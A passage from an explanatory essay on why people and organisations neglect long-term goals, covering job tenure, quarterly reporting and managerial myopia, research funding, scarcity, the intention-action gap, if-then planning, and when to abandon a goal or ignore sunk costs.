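This is the same calculation as exponential discounting with a δ of 0.75 a year, so she would look very impatient to an outsider. But learning self-control wouldn't change her choice. Her employer could change it by paying her in shares that she keeps if she leaves but can't sell for five years. She would then depend on her successor to finish the project, though.

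How much this matters depends on how long people stay in their jobs. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) puts the average tenure of chief executives at 6.7 years. If the risk of leaving is the same every year, a chief executive has an 85% chance of staying each year, and would value B at 13.4 and A at 8.5, and so choose B. If B took ten years, its value would fall to about 6.

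### Measured and unmeasured work

Employees with secure jobs can also neglect the long term if their employer rewards something else. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure.

An engineer might divide a 40-hour week between resolving customers' complaints and designing the next product. Her employer can count the complaints she resolves, but won't know for years whether the design is any good. On a fixed salary, she is willing to work 40 hours and split them equally, as her employer asks. Then the employer offers a bonus for each complaint she resolves. Every hour she moves from design to complaints now earns her more money for no extra effort. If she cares only about pay and effort, she will move all 20 design hours. She may even work 45 hours a week to earn more bonuses, but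 the company will have no new product because she spends none of that time on design.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer in this position may do best to offer no bonus at all, even for work it can measure perfectly. The number of complaints resolved can accurately measure something the company wants, so this problem differs from the drift of a proxy measure. The result holds only if the two tasks compete for the employee's time or effort and she will do some work without a bonus. The case against a bonus would be weaker if complaints gave her ideas for the design, or if she took pride in designing well. Another solution is to divide the tasks between two people and pay a bonus only to the one whose work is easy to measure.

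### Meeting the quarterly target

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and 78% said they would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth. Asked what their companies might do if they seemed likely to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter, about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value. Only 8% said they would change their accounting assumptions, which would have cost the business nothing.

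Their reasons had more to do with careers than with bonuses. Just over three-quarters agreed that meeting targets helped managers' reputations outside the firm, and 40% that it helped employees earn bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." This fits the tenure example, because a manager who loses her job over this quarter's earnings won't be there when the delayed project pays off.

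Only 10.4% of the executives approached took part, and they may not act as they said they would. They had little reason to exaggerate, though, since they were admitting to decisions that would harm their own companies. Most thought these decisions were right in the circumstances because investors reacted so badly to a missed target.

In 1989 the economist Jeremy Stein described how managers can get trapped into sacrificing later profits for current ones even when nobody is deceived. Suppose each firm earns 100 this year, and its manager can add 5 by cutting maintenance, which will cost 6 next year. Investors can't see the cut but know that managers are tempted to make it, so they subtract 5 from whatever a firm reports. A manager who doesn't cut maintenance and reports 100 then looks as if she has earned 95, so she has to make the cut to get credit for the full 100. All the firms would be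 better off if they stopped, but if investors came to trust reported earnings, any manager could gain by cutting maintenance again.

### Does more frequent reporting make it worse?

In theory, frequent reports should make the trap worse, because a good investment may not raise earnings in its first few quarters. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) tested this with American companies between 1950 and 1970. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, required annual reports at first, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. Some stock exchanges required quarterly reports before the SEC did, so the researchers could compare firms that had to start reporting more often with firms whose schedule stayed the same.

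Firms that had to report more often cut their investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets compared with the other firms, and the difference lasted at least five years. Their productivity and sales growth also fell, whereas productivity should have risen if the cuts had only removed wasteful spending. The cuts came mainly in industries where investments take longer to pay off. That is the strongest reason to blame short-term pressure, since a general shortage of good projects wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern.

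In Britain, by contrast, Nallareddy and his co-authors found virtually no effect on investment either when a form of quarterly reporting became mandatory in 2007 or when the requirement was dropped in 2014. But the British rules only required companies to describe events and their general position. By 2010 just 8% of firms gave both sales and earnings in their quarterly reports, so most managers had no new quarterly figure to protect. The British result therefore doesn't contradict the American one, though it suggests that a company can give investors frequent news without cutting investment.

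The experiment in *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* found that frequent reporting made participants' investment decisions modestly more short-term. Regulators hope that frequent reporting will, among other benefits, reduce overinvestment, but it didn't in this experiment.

In September 2025 President Trump revived the idea of ending compulsory quarterly reports. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. According to the Cato Institute (2026), which supports free markets, Trump wants to reduce short-termism, while the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has other reasons. The proposal was not yet in force in late 2026. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives early 2027 as the expected date for final rules on the SEC's main proposals.

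Making quarterly reports voluntary may change little, because if most companies keep publishing them, investors may wonder what the others are hiding. After the British requirement ended, only 9% of the firms that Nallareddy and colleagues studied had stopped by October 2016, and those firms became more likely to lose coverage by financial analysts. Some companies can resist the pressure. Unilever stopped quarterly reports in 2009, and its chief executive, Paul Polman, said that managers no longer discussed delaying a launch by a month or two to meet a quarterly commitment. CCMR (2026), a committee that studies financial regulation, opposes the American proposal. It argues that any short-termism probably comes from a complex mix of market forces, which requiring fewer reports may not change.

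### The case that markets look far enough ahead

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that American companies are too focused on the short term. He points out that critics have made this complaint since about 1980. If companies had been neglecting good investments all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits have been high. Investors in start-ups and private companies should also have made exceptional returns from the projects that public companies passed over, but Kaplan doesn't find that they consistently have.

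Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, adds that corporate spending on research and development rose during the decades when short-termism was supposedly getting worse. Investors have also paid high prices for profits they expected only in the distant future. Amazon's shares, for example, were valuable long before the company earned much.

Kaplan and Roe can explain high profits, rising research spending and the lack of any effect in Britain, but they have more trouble explaining why so many executives would cut research to meet a target, or why more frequent reporting reduced investment mainly where returns came late. Kraft and his colleagues also cite a study by John Asker and others, which found that private American firms invested 6.8% of their assets, compared with 3.7% for public firms.

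Both sides could be partly right. When a public company drops a good project, a competitor or start-up may take it up, so the economy loses less than the company does. Profits could be high but still lower than they would have been under more patient managers. Investors who pay a high price for Amazon shares may still be unable to tell whether another company's poor quarter is due to a promising investment or bad management. There is fairly good evidence that quarterly targets change some managers' decisions, but much weaker evidence that they do great damage to the whole economy.

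### Scientists who are allowed to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he didn't get strong results in time. The method worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the research that followed.

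Most scientists probably wouldn't take that risk. To find out whether different funding would encourage them to, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists who had ordinary NIH grants with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit research organisation. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project, with little tolerance of failure at renewal. HHMI appointed people for five years, let them change direction, and usually renewed them at least once. Those it dropped got two more years of funding while they looked for money elsewhere.

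The researchers compared the HHMI investigators with similar NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they were taking bigger risks. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, they would probably have had fewer failures.

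However, HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random. They also gained money and prestige, which could have helped them attract better students and more citations. The study can't separate the effects of longer grants, freedom in choosing projects and leniency after early failure.

HHMI gave its scientists detailed criticism, both from experts and at annual meetings, but their first review was fairly easy to pass. The second depended much more on performance. Someone trying a new method needs to hear early if it isn't working, and she is more likely to try it if she won't lose her job over that news. Managers of companies that report quarterly earnings can't easily get such feedback without risking their jobs, because investors judge them by the same figures they use to see how the business is doing.

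### Spending before elections

A politician who wants to improve schools over twenty years must first win the next election, and this can affect public spending. In a 2004 study of Russian regions' monthly budgets, Akhmed Akhmedov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that governments spent more shortly before elections, particularly on direct payments to voters. The increase was large but brief, so researchers who look only at annual budgets could easily miss it.

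Incumbents who increased spending were more likely to win. But the increases were smaller in regions with freer media and better-informed voters, presumably because governors had less to gain when more people could see what they were doing. These results come from a young democracy and may overstate the problem in older ones.

In the United States, voters have rewarded politicians for dealing with disasters but not for preparing for them. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported in 2009 that the president's party gained votes in places that received disaster relief, but not in places where the government had spent on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters can see relief arriving, but they can't see the damage that a flood barrier prevented.

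A governor who hands out money before an election may still be pursuing a long-term goal. If she would otherwise lose to someone who plans to cancel her school reforms, the payments may be her best way of protecting them. To judge whether she is pursuing a long-term goal, we would have to see what she does with her next term.

### Planning without money

Lack of money can force people to act for the short term even when nobody is judging them. Suppose a course costs £300 and would bring in an extra £900 after one year. It is an excellent investment for someone with savings. But someone who has to borrow the £300 at 10% a month would owe about £940 after a year (300 × 1.1^12), so she is right to turn the course down, even though she may look as if she doesn't care about the future.

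Poverty might also make it harder to think, as Anandi Mani and three co-authors argued in 2013. They asked shoppers in New Jersey to imagine paying for a car repair. Poorer shoppers did worse than richer ones on tests of reasoning and attention when the repair cost $1,500, but about equally well when it cost $150. The researchers also tested 464 sugar-cane farmers in India, who did better after the harvest, when they had money, than before it.

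Later evidence is mixed. Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten reanalysed the shopping experiments using people's actual incomes instead of dividing them into rich and poor, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. A 2016 study by Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed before or after payday. Those still waiting for their pay did no worse on cognitive tests. They showed more present bias about money but not about effort, which suggests that they were short of cash, not less patient in general. In 2021 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies of the psychology of scarcity, and some clearly replicated while others clearly failed.

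The idea that money worries distract people at work has better support. Supreet Kaur and colleagues randomly varied when low-paid manufacturing workers in India received their wages. Workers who got some of the money early used it to pay debts and buy essentials. Their output then rose by about 7% and they made fewer mistakes, with the largest effects among the poorest. But none of these studies shows that poor people are less able to plan years ahead, because they measured only reasoning, attention or output over a short time.

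In a trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised adults in some villages a small monthly income for 12 years, and adults in other villages the same income for only two. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared the groups after about two years, when both had received similar amounts. People with the 12-year promise had expanded their businesses more. Many had pooled their payments in savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving a lump sum large enough to invest.

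The two groups differed mainly in how much money they expected to receive later, so people on very low incomes were evidently taking the distant future into account. The promise of money for longer may have encouraged them to plan further ahead, or it may have made the risk of a business failing less frightening. Either way, they could pursue longer-term aims once they could count on the money.

More cash does not always have this effect. In a US trial reported by Eva Vivalt and colleagues in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payments increased people's interest in starting a business but had no significant overall effect on education or training. Recipients also worked a little over an hour less per week. They knew the payments would end after three years, which is a short time to qualify for a new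 career or make a business secure.

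## Why intentions fail to become actions

Someone with enough money and a secure job may still not carry out a good plan. The founder with her water tests might decide on Sunday to call six clinics that week and have called none by Friday. This intention–action gap is the difference between what people intend to do and what they do. Psychologists have measured it in two main ways, each suited to a different question.

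### Changing what people intend

In the simplest studies, researchers ask people what they intend to do and later find out what they did. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 such studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies. But correlations can't show that intentions cause behaviour, because people who already run every morning will say they intend to run, and many would run without thinking about it.

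A correlation is also a poor measure of how far people fall short of their intentions. The correlation between intention and action would be a perfect 1 even if everyone did exactly half of what they intended.

Experiments can test whether stronger intentions cause changes in behaviour. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 tests in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary) but changed behaviour by only 0.36. The average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of the control group, but did better on the targeted behaviour than only about 64%.

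The experimental and correlational results agree quite well, although Sheeran and Webb present the experiments as a warning against trusting the correlations. If the correlation of 0.53 were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, strengthening intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behaviour by about 0.35 (0.53 × 0.66), which is almost exactly what happened. So intentions do seem to affect behaviour, but even a large change in them leads to a modest change in behaviour. The effect of intentions could be smaller still if some treatments also changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people a skill.

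### Counting the people who don't follow through

The experiments give an average, so they don't show how many people failed to act. To count them, researchers sort people by whether they intended to do something and whether they did it. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) did this for 10 exercise studies with 3,899 participants, using public health guidelines to decide who was active enough. A 2023 update by Katharina Feil and others covered 22 studies with 29,600 participants, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical research.

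| | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to exercise and did | 42% | 38.7% |
| Intended to exercise but didn't | 36% | 33.0% |
| Didn't intend to exercise but did | 2% | 4.2% |
| Neither intended to exercise nor did | 21% | 26.0% |
| Intention–action gap | 46% | 47.6% |

The gap is a share of those who intended to exercise, not of everyone in the studies. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, give the formula:

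gap = people who intended but didn't act / all people who intended

For 2013 this is 36/(36 + 42), or 46%. (The 2023 shares would also give 46%, slightly below the published 47.6%. They add up to about 102%, so the researchers probably averaged each figure across studies separately.)

Almost all of the mismatch between intention and action comes from people who intended to exercise and didn't. They accounted for 95% of it in 2013 (36 of 38 percentage points) and 89% in 2023. This makes sense because few people exercise enough without meaning to. In the 2013 analysis, only about one in eleven people who didn't intend to exercise enough did so. The pattern might well be reversed for snacking, with many people snacking when they hadn't meant to. Most steps towards a long-term goal are more like exercise, since they take effort and won't happen unless someone means to take them.

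The gap between intention and action can look much larger than it is when people who never intended to act are counted as failing to follow through. *Physical activity behavior pathway from intention to action in older adults* notes that only about a fifth of older adults do the recommended amount of exercise, although most intend to. Some of the other 80% never intended to exercise, so they can't all be counted as failing to follow through. The figures for intention and action also typically come from different studies of different people.

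Sorting people into successes and failures also loses information. If the threshold is 150 minutes of exercise a week, someone who manages 140 counts as a failure, just like someone who does none. Jekauc and colleagues add that researchers often ask about intentions for one period and measure behavior in another. They might ask whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, then ask how many minutes they exercised last week. A person who was ill last week would count as a failure even if she exercised in the other 25 weeks.

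### Five causes

First, the intention may be weak or may not last. Conner and Norman cite an analysis of seven exercise studies in which intention correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when intentions were stable, but only 0.27 when they weren't. Intentions also change more than a single questionnaire can show. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues describe, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active came from day-to-day changes within the same person, and 29% came from differences between people.

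*What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) found that people were more likely to act on an intention to exercise if they were committed to it, had few conflicting goals, expected to enjoy the activity and thought of themselves as people who exercise. According to Sheeran and Webb, intentions that come from a person's own beliefs predict behaviour better than those that come from social pressure. The student who went to university because everyone at her school did might therefore be less likely than the would-be vet to do the work she planned.

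Some changes of mind are sensible. If a runner takes up swimming because her knee has swollen, a study that only compared her running plans with her mileage would still count her as a failure.

People also forget, or miss the moment to act. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier. When they had to divide their attention, 24% forgot. Someone who wants to become a surgeon is unlikely to forget that for long, but could easily forget to ask for a reference in time. Opportunities are easiest to miss when they are brief or rare, or when there are several ways to act and the person hasn't chosen one. The founder could call any of six clinics at any hour of the working week, so there is never a moment when she obviously has to start.

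Some actions also need preparation, which people can neglect even when they strongly intend to act. For example, using a condom requires having one available, and many people who intend to use one don't make sure they have one.

Habits are a third cause, because a familiar place or time of day can set off a familiar action before the person has thought about it. In 2011 David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like the stale popcorn. People with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a meeting room or had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

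The evidence on exercise is less consistent. In a review that Conner and Norman cite, frequent past exercise weakened the link between intention and behaviour in 7 of 14 tests but strengthened it in 4. They think both effects can occur. Someone who has exercised a few times knows what to expect, so her intention is more realistic and more stable. After several hundred times, she may exercise whether or not she has formed an intention that week, so a weak link between her intentions and actions is a good sign.

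Even people who remember a task may put it off because starting it is unpleasant. In 2007 Piers Steel combined 691 correlations from research on procrastination, which he defined as voluntarily delaying something you intend to do despite expecting the delay to leave you worse off. People procrastinated more on tasks they found unpleasant (a correlation of 0.40), as present bias would predict. Conscientious people procrastinated much less (−0.62), but this figure may exaggerate the influence of personality, because questionnaires about conscientiousness and procrastination contain some very similar questions. Anxiety can also keep people from acting on their intentions. Sheeran and Webb cite a study in which people who were worried about a first psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even if they strongly intended to go.

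Finally, some people start acting on an intention and then stop. In 2008 Bernard Vrijens and colleagues studied 4,783 patients who took drugs for high blood pressure from containers that recorded each opening. About half had stopped taking the drug within a year. Those who were still taking it missed about 10% of their doses on any given day. Patients therefore missed many more doses by stopping than by skipping one occasionally, though some probably stopped because of side effects or on a doctor's advice.

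People sometimes let their effort lapse because things are going well. Sheeran and Webb call this coasting, and it is especially likely when people expect to succeed. Announcing an intention can have a similar effect if the goal is to become a certain kind of person. A law student who tells her friends that she will read cases every evening may already feel more like a lawyer, and then read less. Monitoring works better when people make it public, but in the experiments that found this, people reported their progress and not merely their plans.

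Circumstances also affect whether people act on their intentions. In several studies, people with less money or education were less likely to do so. Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal may be harder for them, since someone who works two jobs has less free time to exercise. But the evidence is mixed, and among studies of exercise, income made a difference in only one of five tests.

### If-then plans

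The best-known remedy is the implementation intention, a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the idea in the 1990s. The founder would decide, "If I finish my coffee on Monday morning, I will call the first clinic on the list," instead of only intending to call some clinics this week.

An if-then plan is meant to help her notice the chosen situation sooner, and to make her response more automatic by linking it to that situation in advance. She then doesn't have to decide again on Monday whether to call or whom to call first. Sheeran and Webb compare this to a habit, because the situation triggers the action. Habits usually take many repetitions to form, but she makes the plan only once.

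She can also make an if-then plan for an obstacle: "If I feel like putting off the calls, I will dial the first number before I do anything else." If-then plans are therefore best suited to preventing forgetting and missed opportunities, and may also help with unpleasant tasks and unwanted habits. They should do less for someone who doesn't much want the result. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) found larger effects among people who were highly motivated to pursue the goal. A plan also won't help if she has picked clinics that will never buy her kits, since it only makes her more likely to call them.

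### Large effects in reviews

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65, meaning that the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. That would be an impressive effect for a free exercise that takes a minute.

The newer review by Sheeran and colleagues covers 642 tests and gives lower figures, with effects from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on whether the researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions*, the average effect was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour, the outcome that matters most here. With an effect of 0.27, the average person who planned would do better than about 61% of people who did not.

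Even that may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Suppose the true effect is 0.27 and many researchers each test it with 30 people in each group. Their results will vary by chance, and only effects of at least 0.51 will be statistically significant. About 18% of the studies will find an effect that large, and their average will be about 0.65. If journals published only these studies, an effect of 0.27 would look like one of 0.65, even if every researcher was honest. This happens to match the 2006 figure, but a different sample size would give a different number, so the match doesn't prove that publication bias caused the early result.

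Statistical methods of correcting for missing studies give different results. The Behavioral Scientist reports that one correction reduces the overall average only from 0.36 to 0.35, while another reduces it to 0.15. If the second is closer to the truth, the average planner would do better than only about 56% of people who didn't plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran also co-wrote both reviews. The reviews may still be right, but it would be reassuring if researchers with no stake in the idea reached the same figures.

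Another problem is that many studies rely on people's own reports. According to Conner and Norman, intentions and people's sense of control together explained 26% of the variation in exercise when people reported it themselves, but only 12% when researchers measured it objectively. Someone who has just written down a plan to exercise may be reluctant to admit that she didn't follow it, or may remember exercising more than she did. Medical records and gym entry logs avoid this problem.

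### Small effects at the gym

Large field trials have given mixed results. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a trial with 3,272 employees of a firm that offered free flu vaccinations at work. Among employees who received only a notice of when the clinics were open, 33.1% got vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher when the notice also had a space to write down the day and time they planned to go, a small effect from an inexpensive addition. With a space for the day alone, the rate was 1.5 points higher than with the basic notice, a difference that could have been chance.

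Unlike getting vaccinated, staying fit requires repeated visits. In 2018 Mariana Carrera and colleagues reported a trial with 877 members of a private gym. They asked half of them to choose the days and times when they would come over the next two weeks, and the other half to record when they had exercised in the previous two. Planning did not increase how often members came, although most participants took it seriously and thought it was helpful. The trial was precise enough to rule out a large benefit.

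Choosing a time for the gym isn't the full if-then technique. The members didn't have to write their plans in if-then form or prepare for obstacles, and Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people used that form and rehearsed their plans. It is therefore fair to question the trial as a test of the theory. But a gym or an employer that wants to help thousands of people will probably use something quick, and the quick version didn't work here. Many members may also have already known when they usually went, so choosing times would have told them nothing new.

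In 2021, Milkman and a large team tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Most of the programmes combined planning with reminders and small rewards. About 45% of them significantly raised weekly visits while they were running, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful programme paid members a small bonus for coming back after missing a planned visit. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

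This trial can't show how much planning contributed, because the programmes combined it with other things. But it does show that lasting change is hard to produce, even for dozens of specialists free to design the programmes they thought would work best. The success of the bonus suggests that people need help after the first lapse as much as they do starting.

### When the goal takes years

Most of these studies follow people for weeks or months, and many concern a single behaviour such as exercise. One exception, cited by Conner and Norman, is a six-year study of healthy eating. Intentions that had stayed the same over an earlier six-month period were better predictors of what people ate at the end. But eating is something people do every day, so we can't infer from this study whether someone who intends to start a company will register it.

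With made-up odds of 80% for each of the five links in a long pursuit, about a third of people would get through the first round. If only 52% of people acted on their long-term plans, the rate the 2023 analysis found for exercise, that share would fall to about 21% (0.8^4 × 0.52).

However, someone who fails to act this week can often act next week. If the founder had a 52% chance each week of making her calls, the chance that she still hadn't made them after five weeks would be only 2.5% (0.48^5). The gap would delay her a little but do her goal no real harm. It would matter much more if each step had a deadline. With three deadlines in a row and a 52% chance of meeting each, she would have a 14% chance of meeting them all.

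This calculation assumes that whether someone acts in one week is independent of whether they acted in earlier weeks, which may be false. Half of the people in a study could fail to act because everyone acts about half the time, or because half of them always act and the others never do. In the second case, 48% of people would still not have made their calls after five weeks, or after five years. Measuring each person's intention and behaviour once doesn't distinguish these cases, although they have very different consequences for someone with a ten-year goal. The truth is probably in between. Conscientious people will act more often than others in most weeks, and people with strong present bias may put off the same task every time.

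This is why Jekauc and colleagues want researchers to follow the same people from day to day. In their example, a researcher asks someone each day from Monday to Friday whether she intends to go to Friday's fitness class, then records whether she goes. If she said yes until Thursday and then changed her mind, she needs different help from someone who still said yes on Friday but forgot to go.

Habits may be more useful than plans for steps that a person has to repeat for years. In a 2010 study, Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to do something new every day for 12 weeks in response to the same cue, such as drinking a glass of water with lunch. Among the volunteers whose progress fit a clear curve, the behaviour took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get. Individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days, and missing a single day made little difference.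 These results rely on the volunteers' own ratings of how automatic the behaviour felt, and harder actions, such as telephoning strangers, may take longer to become habits.

Only some steps towards a long-term goal are repeated often enough to become habits. A novelist can write every Sunday, but she will look for a literary agent only once or twice in her life. An if-then plan is better suited to finding an agent, as it was to the flu vaccination.

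Habits and if-then plans also have a drawback for long-term goals, because they work by making people think less when they act. If the clinics start ordering their kits online, the founder could keep phoning them every Monday out of habit. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, ask what kind of if-then plan would make people persistent but still flexible. The founder could try adding an if-then plan for when to change her approach: "If fewer than two clinics in a month order after I call, I will look for another way to reach them."

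## Keeping, revising and abandoning a goal

Besides changing how she reaches the clinics, the founder could stop selling water tests altogether. That would count as a failure in a completion rate, but it might be her best decision in ten years. Whether it was a good decision depends on what she could reasonably have expected from carrying on, given what she knew when she stopped.

### Goals expire

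A goal can become pointless while someone is still pursuing it. The government might pipe clean water to the founder's villages, or a charity might start giving away better kits. If a goal has a 10% chance of becoming pointless each year, it has a 35% chance of still being worth pursuing after ten years (0.9^10).

| Yearly chance of losing its point | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
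|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |

Suppose each person's goal has a 10% chance of expiring every year, and everyone drops their goal as soon as it expires and never earlier. Within ten years 65% of people will have given up, all of them rightly. A researcher who recorded only who was still going couldn't tell this group from one in which 65% had quit out of boredom.

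These risks are invented, and real ones probably aren't constant. Many goals may be most likely to fail early, when people know least about them. In that case, a goal that has already lasted five years is less likely to fail than a new one.

### Changing over a life

People can also stop wanting what they set out to get. Someone who chooses a career at 20 has to guess what she will care about at 45. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argued that people guess wrong because they expect to stay much as they are. Most of the study's 19,000 participants, aged 18 to 68, came from the website of a French television programme about happiness. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' reports, since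 both covered ages 30 to 40.

Across adult life, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. This was true of personality, values and preferences such as favourite music. In another experiment, with 170 people, some said what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. They offered $129 on average. Others would pay only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. Someone who works for years towards a goal takes a similar risk, because she pays now for something she may no longer want when she gets it. (Some bands also get worse in ten years, which could explain part of the difference.)

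Medical Xpress' *People underestimate how much they might change in the future* (2013) reported the complaint that most of the study's participants were women, although the researchers found the same pattern when they analysed men separately. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and his co-authors had tried to check those memories against an American survey that tested the same people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the survey's two tests scored 0.52, the study participants' memories 0.51 and their predictions 0.65. This suggests that the memories were about right and that participants predicted too little change, but the comparison mixes different people, countries and questionnaires.

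*Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used the same American survey to compare 2,390 adults' predictions with what happened about nine years later. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate about how much their satisfaction with life would change (38%) or expected too much change (26%). But the remaining 36% expected too little, which made underestimating the more common mistake. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that people underestimated their own change, though only by about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Average satisfaction had stayed level because some people's rose while others' fell.

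Asking people to predict their future ratings can hide change that they expect. Suppose a woman rates her sociability at 5 and is sure that in ten years it will be either 4 or 6, with equal chances of each. Her best single guess is 5, so a researcher would record that she expects no change. Quoidbach and his colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking another group directly how much they would "change as a person". These people also predicted less change than older people reported. People probably do underestimate how much they will change, but the size of the error is uncertain.

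The direction of the error may matter more for long-term plans. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tested students and new graduates twice, either a year or four months apart. In the year-long study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale but dropped by 12.3. Those whose scores rose had predicted a rise of 7.7 and gained 13.1. If this holds over longer periods, someone planning a ten-year project may count on becoming more organised and not allow for becoming less so.

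A lasting change in what someone wants is a good reason to drop a goal. A medical student who wants to leave whenever exams approach, but is glad each summer that she stayed, is probably reacting to the exams. If she has wanted to leave for two years, in good weeks as well as bad ones, staying would mean working for a goal that is no longer her own.

### What the option to quit is worth

Suppose a ten-year project costs 1 a year and has a 30% chance of paying 30 at the end. For someone who has to commit to all ten years, it is worth 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1, so she shouldn't start. But if she will know after two years whether it is going to succeed, she can stop then if the news is bad. She pays 2 for certain, and pays the other 8 only in the 30% of cases where she will collect the 30:

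−2 + 0.3 × (30 − 8) = 4.6

The chance of success and the payoff are the same as before. The whole gain of 5.6 comes from the 70% of cases in which she avoids spending 8. If the answer comes after k years instead of two, the project is worth 6 − 0.7k, so each year of waiting lowers that value by 0.7. The project is worth starting if the answer will come within about eight and a half years.

Real evidence is rarely so clear. Suppose the sign she gets after two years is right 80% of the time, whether the project is going to succeed or fail. If she continues only after a good sign, the project is worth about 2.2, but in 6% of cases (0.3 × 0.2) she will abandon a project that would have succeeded. She would regret it if she found out, but her rule would still be a good one. If she gave up after two years regardless of the sign, the project would be worth −2, which is worse than committing to all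 ten years.

### Staying too long and leaving too soon

Sunk costs, the money and time a person can't get back, shouldn't affect whether she continues. She should continue if the chance of success multiplied by 30 is greater than the cost of the remaining years.

| Years completed | Cost still to come | Lowest chance of success that justifies going on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 27% |
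| 5 | 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 2 | 7% |

It can be rational to continue with a goal in the ninth year despite having only a 10% chance of success. If continuing means giving up 2 units of value for an expected return of 3, it is worthwhile regardless of the eight years already spent. We therefore can't conclude that people are honouring sunk costs just because they become harder to dissuade as they get closer to the end.

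To test for the sunk-cost error, researchers have to vary past costs while keeping the future the same. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment in which a university theatre gave discounts to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers. Those who had paid full price went to about 4.1 of the first five plays, and those with a discount went to about 3.3, though neither group had to pay anything more to attend. The difference had faded by the second half of the season. In 1995 Barry Staw and Ha Hoang found that American basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after allowing for how well they played. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-examined this in 1999 with better controls and found a smaller effect.

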